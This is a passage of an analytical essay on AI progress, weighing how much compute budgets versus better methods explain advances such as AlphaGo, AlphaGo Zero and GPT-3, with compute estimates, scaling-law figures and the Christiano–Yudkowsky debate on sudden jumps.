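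Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden advance to how few people had tried to build better Go programs. When a problem has received little investment, many improvements remain, and the first serious team can make them all at once. In a valuable industry, many companies are already searching for improvements, so each new advance adds only a little to what rivals have. An invention may still appear suddenly, but it usually starts out too crude to matter much. The Wright brothers' aeroplane needed years of improvement before it had large effects, and by then aviation was becoming an industry.

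Christiano backed this up with a rough measurement. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, a stone being roughly one amateur rank or 230 rating points. The Fan Hui version was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, and greater computing power during games explained about one of those, so it was roughly on schedule. AlphaGo Zero was ahead of schedule. Its rating was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, which was 16 years of progress at 200 points a year, but it arrived after five. After allowing for hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate differences between strong programs, Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years ahead, but he eventually settled on ten. He therefore accepted that there had been a large jump, and disputed only what it implied for advanced AI, which he expected many rich companies to be working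 on.

Yudkowsky's best argument was that steady progress in technology need not produce steady progress in what the technology can do. He pointed out that AlphaGo's developers mostly combined existing techniques, yet Go performance broke away from its trend. A well-funded field could likewise gather nearly all the ingredients of a powerful system without getting a proportionate share of its abilities. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it started. He also cited human evolution, since chimpanzees have most of the same mental equipment as humans but nothing close to the same effect on the world.

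He also doubted that investment guarantees foresight. Huge sums depend on judging financial markets correctly, yet he thought the markets had reacted late to Covid and the mortgage crisis. If investors can miss such things, AI companies could overlook an important idea until one of them tries it.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was using a stone as a fixed number of rating points. Yudkowsky accepted the unit.

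Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could point to a clear test of their disagreement. Christiano asked for a near-term prediction on which their views would differ, but Yudkowsky's clearest expectations were about systems that did not yet exist. They also discussed the record of chess programs, which had received much more investment than Go programs, but neither was sure how large a jump neural networks had caused.

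AlphaZero's matches give a partial answer. In chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish, a leading program, and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. In shogi, which has probably received less attention than chess, it beat the champion program Elmo with 90 wins, two draws and eight losses, a lead of about 400 points. In Go, even the single-machine AlphaGo of 2015 had been more than 900 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Similar methods therefore gave the smallest lead in chess, where programmers had worked longest, as Christiano's view would predict.

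The comparison is rough, because the programs ran on different hardware and, as Silver and colleagues note, draws reduce rating differences in chess. The comparison also depends on what counts as a neglected problem. Go programming was neglected, but neural networks were not, and DeepMind made its advance by applying neural networks to Go. The Wright brothers likewise had few competitors in aeroplanes but many in balloons and airships. Christiano's argument against sudden jumps holds only if heavy investment in AI also reaches the problem where the next advance will occur.

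## GPT-3 and the firms that could have built it earlier

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all much richer than OpenAI, had each announced large language models in the year before OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest of those models. These companies had the money to build a model that size, so a larger budget can explain GPT-3 only if there is also some reason why they did not spend it.

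### The step from earlier models

A language model's training compute depends mainly on its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. As with AlexNet, the corrections triple this, to six operations per parameter per token. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which by their count took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Google's T5 needs three operations per parameter per token, because only half of its parameters work on each token.

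The same rule gives estimates for other models. Microsoft's announcement, *Turing-NLG*, describes training a model with 17 billion parameters for 300,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That is 157 billion tokens in total, which gives an estimate of 186 petaflop/s-days. Microsoft copied this schedule from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which had 8.3 billion parameters according to BigDATAwire (2020), so Megatron-LM probably used about 91 petaflop/s-days.

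Google's chatbot Meena had only 2.6 billion parameters, but it processed far more text. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, including repeats, over 30 days. Meena used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days by the six-operation rule, or about 900 if only half of its parameters were used for each token, as in T5.

| Model | Laboratory | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Compute (pfs-days) | GPT-3's compute as a multiple |
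|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 | "tens" | 40 to 180 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 | 91 | 40 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 | 382 | 9.5 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 | 900 to 1,800 | 2 to 4 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 | 186 | 20 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 3,640 | 1 |

Brown and colleagues say only that GPT-2 took "tens" of petaflop/s-days to train. If that means 20 to 90, GPT-3 used 40 to 180 times as much compute fifteen months later. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, the increase would have been about 7.5-fold.

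GPT-3 used 20 times the compute of Turing-NLG, which had the most parameters of any earlier dense model (one that uses all of its parameters on every token). But the step up from Meena, GPT-3's closest rival in compute, was much smaller. Meena had used a quarter to a half of GPT-3's compute four months earlier.

Google and OpenAI divided their compute very differently between model size and training tokens. Google passed Meena's training text through a small network 164 times. OpenAI trained a network 67 times as large and did not complete even one pass through most of its text. With Meena's compute, Google could have trained a model of 43 to 87 billion parameters, at least two and a half times the size of Turing-NLG, on as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on. OpenAI's own research into how performance depends on scale led Brown and colleagues to train larger models on fewer tokens than was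 usual. The gap between Google and OpenAI was therefore partly a difference in spending and partly a difference in how each thought compute should be used.

### Old chips in a large cluster

GPT-3 was trained on V100 chips, which had been on sale for two or three years and which Microsoft had also used for Turing-NLG. NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World’s Largest Transformer Language Model* lists 16 machines with 16 V100s each. Each operation therefore cost the two laboratories roughly the same, and nearly all of the twentyfold difference in compute came from higher spending on GPT-3.

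Prices had also changed little since GPT-2. Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar improve 1.35- to 1.49-fold a year, which implies a 1.5- to 1.6-fold improvement over the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the logarithmic rule, spending accounts for 86% to 93% of the growth in compute between the two models. At Epoch AI's rates, a project with Turing-NLG's budget would have had to wait seven and a half to ten years to afford GPT-3's training run, and a project with Meena's budget two to five years.

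A company of Google's size could have afforded GPT-3's training run even earlier. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used at least half as much compute as GPT-3 did, and Google researchers published the Transformer. Google therefore had the method and the resources for about two and a half years before GPT-3.

OpenAI's main advantage over most groups was a very large cluster. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), GPT-3 took 14.8 days to train, compared with 20 for T5 and 30 for Meena. To finish in that time, the cluster had to perform about 246 × 10^15 operations a second. If each V100 chip reached 25% to 35% of its rated speed, as Li and Epoch AI assume, OpenAI needed about 6,300 to 8,800 of them. At 25%, the 256 chips used for Turing-NLG would have taken about 17 months to train GPT-3.

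In principle, a group with an ordinary budget could have paid for GPT-3's computation. Andy Jones calculated in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that the cheapest gaming cards could deliver a petaflop/s-day for $25, which would put GPT-3 at about $91,000. He suspected that other bottlenecks made such efficiency impossible, because otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner. Slow connections between gaming cards are one such bottleneck, and staffing is another. Brown and colleagues credit seven people with building the large models and the software to split them across chips, and six others with tuning the clusters.

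GPT-3's training run was expensive even for OpenAI. A bug in its filtering software left parts of some test sets in the training text, and Brown and colleagues write that the cost of training made it infeasible to retrain the model. They dropped several tests from their results instead.

The extra compute also seems to have produced most of the gain. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design, apart from sparser attention in some layers, and left out many improvements that other laboratories had made in the previous two years. Given only examples in the input, GPT-2 answered 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard set, and GPT-3 answered 30%. OpenAI also improved the training text, most of which it took from the web at little cost. But it trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same text, and the larger versions did better on most tasks.

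### How OpenAI paid for it

OpenAI began as a non-profit that relied on donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investment, and in July of that year Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion. Brown and colleagues report training GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, but they do not give a price, so it is unknown how much of Microsoft's investment went into GPT-3.

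In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggests a motive for OpenAI's change of structure. DeepMind could rely on Google for long-term funding and had far more staff, so OpenAI could not compete at the same kind of research. It bet instead that simple networks would become powerful if they were large enough, and the new structure let it raise money for chips and salaries. If the bet succeeded, the results would attract more money for still larger models. This is an outsider's interpretation, but OpenAI's staff had expressed the same belief before GPT-3.

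Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project, had co-written OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the growth in training compute. Branwen quotes Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and was by then at OpenAI, as saying in summer 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." In their list of contributions, Brown and colleagues describe Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up models like GPT-3. They credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would continue to improve.

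Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published their evidence early in 2020. They measured how well a language model predicts text by its loss, an error score that is lower for better predictions, and fitted a formula to it:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about a tenth, since 10^(−0.048) is about 0.9. This gave OpenAI a reason to expect that a much larger model would predict text better, but the formula did not predict what the model would be able to do. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that learning from examples in the input would improve in the same way, and described GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

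Jones noted that Kaplan's group expected the formula to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Branwen replied that this estimate was very vague and that the formula could fail anywhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Either way, OpenAI's published research supported a run of GPT-3's size better than one a hundred times larger.

### What $5 million meant to a large firm

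Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research, so Jones's figure of $5 million for GPT-3's training run equals a little over two hours of one firm's research budget. Adding his guess of $10 million for labour brings the total to less than seven hours. Each firm spent another $20 billion or so a year on buildings and equipment. Jones also pointed to Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, which was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he thought was much further from the market.

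Given these figures, a lack of money cannot have been the reason. But a research team could not have got the money as easily as the figures suggest, because most of the $20 billion was already meant for other purposes. A commenter on Jones's essay wondered how many people at Google could sign a cheque for $15 million, and thought at least one of them would have had to believe the model had a large market. No public record shows whether anyone at Google asked for the money and was refused, or nobody asked.

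### Did rivals lack conviction?

In a comment on Jones's essay, Branwen doubted that Google's laboratories shared OpenAI's conviction. He thought that Google Brain and DeepMind both had the hardware, budgets and people. In his view, Google Brain was too practical and short-term to make an expensive bet on an unproven idea, though it would build a very large translation model that it expected to use in Google Translate. He thought DeepMind believed it had to invent the parts of an intelligent system one at a time, as though reconstructing an animal's brain. It spent heavily on scale only after a design had been shown to work, as with AlphaZero.

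Branwen worked from published research and public remarks, without an inside account of how either laboratory made its decisions. His description of DeepMind matches its Go programs fairly well, since DeepMind spent the most on AlphaGo's successors, after AlphaGo had already won. His description of Google Brain is harder to reconcile with Meena, which took a quarter to a half of GPT-3's compute, because Google was willing to pay for a long training run, at least for a chatbot.

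Rivals also believed that larger models were better. Microsoft wrote in its Turing-NLG announcement that performance improved with the size of the model and the variety of its training data, even with fewer examples of the task. Another commenter on Jones's essay recalled that Google's T5 team had treated model size as key to progress. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published an early study of scaling in 2017, which Brown and colleagues list among the papers that found smooth improvement with size. The basic finding had therefore been public for more than two years when GPT-3 appeared.

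The disagreement was probably about how far the improvement would go. When Microsoft doubled the size of Megatron-LM, the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose by only 1.5 percentage points. One group of researchers concluded that further expansion "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". Branwen favoured scaling, but he too had suspected from the results of Meena, Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG that the gains were starting to shrink. He expected that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further.

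GPT-3 then scored 76% on LAMBADA without any examples, eight points above the previous best, and 86% when its input included some. The sceptics were wrong, but before May 2020 the recent evidence supported them, so a laboratory could reasonably decide against a $5 million run. OpenAI instead gave more weight to the long trend than to the last disappointing result.

### Other aims and uncertain profits

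Many researchers at Google and Microsoft were working on models meant for fine-tuning. This was the usual way to use a language model, and it involved training the model further on thousands of examples of a particular task. OpenAI wanted a model that could do new tasks without this step, although earlier attempts had scored far below fine-tuned models. On one test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-2 had been more than 35 points behind.

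Even after GPT-3, a company that wanted the best score on a known task often did better with a smaller model. The table compares GPT-3 with a version of T5 that Google had trained further to answer questions from memory. T5's original training used about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

| Question set | T5, fine-tuned | GPT-3, with examples in its input |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.6% | 29.9% |
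| WebQuestions | 44.7% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 60.5% | 71.2% |

The tests in the table are not quite fair to GPT-3, which had no special training for them. The comparison still mattered to product teams, because they could usually collect the examples needed for fine-tuning. Microsoft developed Turing-NLG in a group whose work fed into Bing, Office and Xbox, and its announcement discusses summarising documents and answering questions about them at length. According to the announcement, Turing-NLG needed only a few thousand examples to beat an older system that had made several training passes over all the available data. A company with these aims had little need for a model that worked without fine-tuning.

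The commercial return was also doubtful. One commenter on Jones's essay could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for, since it probably cost much more to run than Gmail's text prediction and might add little value. Another replied that better representations of text would be worth billions to Google's search and advertising businesses, and a third pointed out that Google already used BERT, one of its own smaller language models, in search. Jones also considered that a trained model has no patent-like protection, so if several companies built one, competition would drive profits towards zero and each would have less reason to spend a billion dollars on it. He doubted this would matter much while there were still so many human-run systems to replace.

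Running costs were a weaker objection. Brown and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages, which is a few cents' worth of electricity. Jones assumed that the hardware cost five times as much as the electricity and estimated that GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar.

These doubts were common enough in 2020 that they could have influenced Google and Microsoft, but the commenters were guessing at what executives thought. Microsoft's case is better documented. It put money and machines into OpenAI while its own researchers were building a much smaller model for its products, so it must have seen some value in large language models. Investing in OpenAI may have been a cheaper way to take the risk than giving its own researchers a cluster of the same size, but this is also a guess.

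### Engineering limits

According to Microsoft, a model with more than 1.3 billion parameters was too large to train on one GPU, even one with 32 gigabytes of memory. Megatron-LM's software split a model of Turing-NLG's size across 16 GPUs. Microsoft's new software, DeepSpeed, split it across only four, which freed the others to process more text. Microsoft could therefore train with 256 GPUs instead of the 1,024 that Megatron-LM's software alone would have needed, and in a third of the time.

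This limit helps to explain why nobody built GPT-3 in 2018, but it explains less about 2020. Synced (2020) reported in February that, according to Microsoft, part of the new software could train models with 100 billion parameters on existing GPU clusters. OpenAI wrote its own software for splitting GPT-3, but other firms had the skill to make such a tool. Microsoft and Nvidia were, if anything, ahead of OpenAI in publishing them.

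A commenter on Jones's essay suggested that laboratories might have to approach large models in stages, because building a model of 100 billion parameters teaches them how to build one of a trillion. OpenAI did train smaller versions of GPT-3, but the largest of these had 13 billion parameters, so the last step was a more than thirteenfold increase. A laboratory with enough chips evidently did not need many stages. The supply of connected chips was probably the harder constraint. A researcher at Google or Microsoft who wanted thousands of them for two weeks would have had to take them from other projects. Google sometimes allowed this, as when it trained Meena on 2,048 processor cores.

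### An overhang in research budgets

Branwen thought GPT-3 used up one overhang, the gap between what corporate laboratories usually spent on a computer science project and what they could have spent without going beyond the scale of ordinary industrial research. He thought a far larger advance was possible but would have needed money of a different order, which he compared to a tenth of what a drug company spends on a single failed drug.

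On this view, GPT-3 was possible because of an unused ability to pay rather than a stock of cheap hardware, since the chips were old and other laboratories had them too. But some industrial projects were already near the spending limit before GPT-3. Google had spent within a factor of four of GPT-3's cost on one language model, Meena, and DeepMind had done the same on a Go program. The larger gap was in what laboratories were willing to spend on a general language model with no particular product in mind.

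On 26 October 2020, five months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Branwen noted that nobody else had announced a dense model larger than Turing-NLG. He took this as further evidence that rivals lacked conviction, but five months is a short time for a firm to write the software, gather the text and find several thousand free chips. Microsoft and Nvidia later trained a model with 530 billion parameters, which *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* describes as three times the size of the largest earlier model of its kind.

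By 2022 the laboratories had changed course. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen wrote that several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale. Doubt about whether a very large model was worth building had probably helped to hold them back, and GPT-3's results had removed much of it. But software and chips had also improved in the two years after GPT-3, so the change does not show how much that doubt mattered on its own. Jones had expected rich firms to react within months. Nine months after his essay, he still thought that they could afford far larger models, but he had found that persuading the people who control the budgets was much harder than he had assumed.

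## Experiments that vary the compute and keep the method

OpenAI paid for about 20 times as much compute as Microsoft had used on Turing-NLG, but that alone doesn't prove that the extra compute made GPT-3 better. A larger budget explains an advance only if the new method would have fallen short on the old budget. Nobody can test that directly, but laboratories sometimes come fairly close by training one system at several sizes or running it on different numbers of chips.

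A full test would run both the old method and the new one on a small budget and on a large one. Published records usually contain the old method on a small budget and the new method on a large one. The old method on a large budget is the hardest result to find, since a laboratory with that much money would rather spend it on the better method.

### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

Silver and colleagues varied the chips that AlphaGo used during its games but kept its trained networks the same. Every version had two seconds per move.

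| Machines | CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| one | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| one | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| one | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| many | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| many | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| many | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| many | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, while going from eight GPUs to the 176 of the match version added only 250. Silver and colleagues don't explain why one GPU did so badly. The eight-GPU version normally used two GPUs for the policy network and six for the value network, so with a single GPU the search was probably waiting for both networks.

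With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, so its lead over other programs didn't depend on a large machine. Its win over Fan Hui did depend partly on more hardware, though. Fan's rating was 2,908, so the eight-GPU version would have won about 47% of its games against him and about 45% of five-game matches. By the same calculation, the version that played him would have won about 79% of games and 93% of matches. These figures are rough, because the formal games had longer time limits than the rating games, but they suggest that the extra machines turned an even match into a likely win.

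In a second tournament, DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, all on a single machine. The full program had a rating of 2,890, compared with 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the quick simulated games, and 2,077 without the policy network. With neither network, AlphaGo was an ordinary Monte Carlo program with a rating of 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's 1,929.

The two networks together added 1,433 points, nearly six times as much as spreading the search over many machines. But they ran on eight GPUs, while the version without them would not have benefited from any, so the 1,433 points can't sensibly be divided between hardware and method.

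None of these tests changed how much compute went into training. DeepMind came closest by comparing policy networks of different widths. The network used in matches had 192 filters per layer. A network with 128 filters needs less than half as much arithmetic for each position, and one with 256 needs nearly twice as much. When the networks chose moves without search, the large one won 67% of its games against the match network and the small one won 36%.

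In the full program, the large network had only a slight advantage over the small one. AlphaGo won 55% of its games against the match version with the large network and 53% with the small one. The large network had better judgement, but it took 7.1 milliseconds per position, compared with 2.8 for the small one, so the program examined fewer positions. A group with less money could apparently have trained a much smaller policy network and lost very little playing strength.

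The information the network received about the board mattered more, and it took no extra time. DeepMind's engineers described each position in 48 layers of data, including how many empty points surround a group of stones. With only 12 layers, AlphaGo won 34% of its games against the match version, and with four it won 15%.

### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI varied training compute by training eight networks of the same general design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. At six operations per parameter per token, the smallest took about 2.6 petaflop/s-days and the second largest, with 13 billion parameters, about 270. GPT-3, the largest, took 3,640.

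Some of the smaller versions of GPT-3 show roughly what OpenAI's method could do with the compute Microsoft used for Turing-NLG. Turing-NLG took 186 petaflop/s-days, which is between the roughly 140 used for the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and the amount used for the 13-billion version. Results improved fairly smoothly with size on most tasks, whether the input contained many worked examples, one, or none. With only Microsoft's compute, OpenAI would have got a model that did worse on most tests.

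A smaller model would also have lost some of GPT-3's most unusual ability, which was using examples in the input to do a task better. Across 42 tests, scores with several examples rose faster with model size than scores with none, so here too the method depended on the compute. At full size, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

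Extra compute didn't help on every task. Even at full size, GPT-3 struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with ANLI, a benchmark for judging whether one statement follows from another.

### The scaling laws behind the decision

OpenAI had run a more systematic version of this experiment before it built GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate formula for each resource, assuming that the other two were plentiful. The formula for training compute, which had encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3, has an exponent of about −0.05. The other two are:

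loss ∝ (parameters)^(−0.076)

loss ∝ (training tokens)^(−0.095)

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, doubling the text by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3.4%. If a laboratory increases only the parameters or only the text, the gains soon shrink. Spending more on chips is therefore not enough without more text, much as AlexNet's graphics cards would have been of little use without ImageNet.

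The design of the Transformer mattered much less than compute, within wide limits. Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and changed the network's shape. A network with six very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. That difference is smaller than the gain from doubling compute once.

Changing the kind of network had a larger effect. The LSTM, the usual design for language before the Transformer, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A Transformer can use every earlier token directly. With equal numbers of parameters, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but predicted later tokens less accurately. We can't tell from this comparison how much more compute an LSTM would have needed to catch up, or whether it could have.

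GPT-3 used twenty times as much compute as Turing-NLG, which by these formulas should reduce the loss by about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI also found that the best way to divide a budget is to increase parameters in proportion to compute^0.73 and tokens in proportion to compute^0.27. Shrinking GPT-3 by this rule to Turing-NLG's compute gives a model with about 20 billion parameters, trained on about 130 billion tokens. Microsoft trained 17 billion parameters on 157 billion tokens. The rule would therefore have led to almost the model that Microsoft built, which is good evidence that compute made most of the difference between GPT-3 and Turing-NLG.

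The largest network in the scaling study, however, had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so OpenAI was extrapolating a long way when it committed the money.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Researchers can also fix the result and measure how much compute later methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for AlexNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their copy of AlexNet included the right category in its five guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures, slightly fewer than the original. They then trained later networks until each matched the copy's accuracy.

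AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training pictures, at 0.77 billion operations per picture (here a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one). EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed four passes at 0.39 billion:

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) = 44

The compute required fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

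Progress was uneven. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used 2.6 times as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes over the training data, so it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 4.3 times less compute. VGG-11, a popular network from the same year, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach that accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

The 44-fold figure also depends on how Hernandez and Brown measured it. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if they had stopped it there, the improvement would have been 30-fold. They also made the later networks' corrections shrink more smoothly during training, which often made those networks look two to four times more efficient.

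Their largest factor is for translation, where they estimate that the Transformer matched Seq2Seq, Google's 2014 system, with 61 times less compute. But they put Seq2Seq's compute at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times the figure in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The higher figure may cover several networks whose outputs Google combined. With the lower figure, the factor would be about 12.

The dollar cost of repeating an old result can fall much faster than the number of operations required. In a public contest called DawnBench, the cost of training an image classifier to the level of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, fell from $2,323 to $12.60 within about a year. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach that level fell only tenfold over four years. Newer chips, cheaper cloud rental and better use of the hardware account for much of the difference.

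Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute from 2012 to 2018 by the 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 20% of that increase. Hernandez and Brown call this estimate speculative and suspect that 25 is too low, because researchers can measure efficiency at a given level of performance only after someone has reached that level.

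The 44-fold figure covers only the years after AlexNet and leaves out the step to AlexNet itself, which matters a great deal for explaining sudden advances. Hernandez and Brown didn't try to calculate how much compute earlier systems would have needed to match AlexNet. For Go, they do guess that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's Atari program, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, or more. If the same is true of image recognition, AlexNet's method saved far more compute than any of the later improvements.

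### Cheap repetitions of AlphaGo Zero

Within about a year, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero using an eighth of the compute, by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Its full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it caught up a little over halfway through.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street trained through games against itself on at most 28 V100 chips for 19 days, or about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, had used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. At Li's rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, KataGo's run would have cost about $18,500 and Facebook's about $970,000. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both simulated the same number of continuations per move.

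Wu removed one technique at a time, in runs of about two days, to find out which ones had reduced the compute needed. The last column gives how much longer training took to reach the same rating without each technique.

| Technique | How it helps | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Quick searches on most moves | The program finishes more games, so it learns from more results | 1.37 |
| Forced trials of unlikely moves | The program discovers good moves it would have ignored, and Wu discards the bad ones before training | 1.25 |
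| Global pooling | The network can take the whole board into account | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | The network learns more from each position | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | The network gets feedback about the part of the board it misjudged | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The network need not discover some basic tactics for itself | 1.55 |

The product of these factors is about 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks several of the techniques help more than the short runs showed, and that differences in software and hardware explain some of the remaining gap. He didn't have the resources to repeat the larger projects for an exact comparison.

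### Why a cheap repetition says little about the original

Explaining AlphaGo Zero depends on knowing which of KataGo's techniques DeepMind could have used in 2017, though KataGo's results might suggest that DeepMind used about fifty times as much compute as it needed.

DeepMind could have used at least two of KataGo's techniques in AlphaGo Zero. Facebook researchers had published the idea of predicting the opponent's reply in 2016. DeepMind's own 2015 networks had received Go-specific inputs much like KataGo's, but it left them out of AlphaGo Zero because it wanted the program to rely on as little human knowledge as possible. In Wu's tests, these two techniques together made training about twice as fast. Most of the others came from work published later or from Wu himself. DeepMind could therefore probably have halved its compute, which is far less than a fiftyfold saving.

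Wu also knew that the basic method worked, because DeepMind had already published it. A laboratory trying something for the first time has to spend resources on approaches that fail, and it doesn't know how large a run will be enough. Wu could measure his program against published networks from ELF OpenGo and from Leela Zero, a project in which volunteers had trained a Go program over several years, and he drew on the Leela Zero community's informal experiments. His 1.4 GPU-years include none of that work.

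The same problem affects the figures for AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run of each network, but EfficientNet's designers used an automatic search over possible designs. Such searches, like the one in OpenAI's 2018 series, can take far more compute than training the network they select.

Within months of GPT-3's release, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) reported similar performance from models with several orders of magnitude fewer parameters. Schick and Schütze rewrote each task as a sentence with a gap to fill, added a description of the task, and trained the models further on examples. OpenAI had set out to avoid that further training, so the smaller models did not reproduce GPT-3's unusual ability to perform tasks without it.

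Repeating a result with much less compute proves that the original amount wasn't strictly necessary and that a group with ordinary resources can catch up, but a larger budget is still an advantage. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later and stronger networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as many as the run that beat ELF OpenGo.

### Better methods on a fixed budget

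Kaplan and colleagues did not compare the LSTM with the Transformer at equal compute, but *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) does so for a modern descendant of the LSTM. At every passage length in the study, the recurrent network made better use of the same amount of compute, and its advantage grew with the length of the passage. A Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the compute it needs rises with the square of the length, leaving less for parameters and training text on long passages.

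This is evidence that a better design can raise performance without a larger budget. But to get this evidence, researchers had to train both designs many times, with different model sizes and passage lengths. The result also might not hold for much larger models.

Improvements found for one problem don't always carry over to another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) treats KataGo as the closest precedent for training a strong chess program on limited compute. It warns that KataGo's quick searches, which let the program finish more of its long Go games, may be the wrong choice in chess, where more thoroughly searched positions could be more useful. Researchers have to test each such choice again for the new game, which also uses compute.

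The table compares what extra compute and better methods achieved in each case. The units differ between rows.

| Case | What extra compute bought | What the method bought |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | A second graphics card and a larger network: 1.2 percentage points less error | Later methods: the same accuracy with 44 times less compute |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 22 times as many GPUs during games: 250 rating points | Two neural networks, with eight GPUs to run them: 1,433 rating points |
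| Learning Go by self-play | 29 times as much GPU time for KataGo's later networks: stronger play | KataGo's techniques and software: ELF OpenGo's level with about 50 times less compute |
| GPT-3 | 20 times Turing-NLG's compute: about 14% lower loss by the scaling law, and higher scores on most tests | Several examples in the input: about 7 percentage points on TriviaQA |

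## Forecasts from the spending trend, and spending since

Larger budgets can keep producing advances in AI only as long as budgets can grow. After OpenAI published its compute trend in May 2018, several people tried to forecast how long budgets could keep growing, or what the growth would lead to. Most of the dates they gave have now passed, so their forecasts can be used to test the budget explanation.

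### Carey's ceiling

Carey argued that the trend would have to end once nobody could afford the next run. The largest run so far, AlphaGo Zero, had cost perhaps $10 million including experiments, and the cost of the largest runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey then estimated the most anyone could pay.

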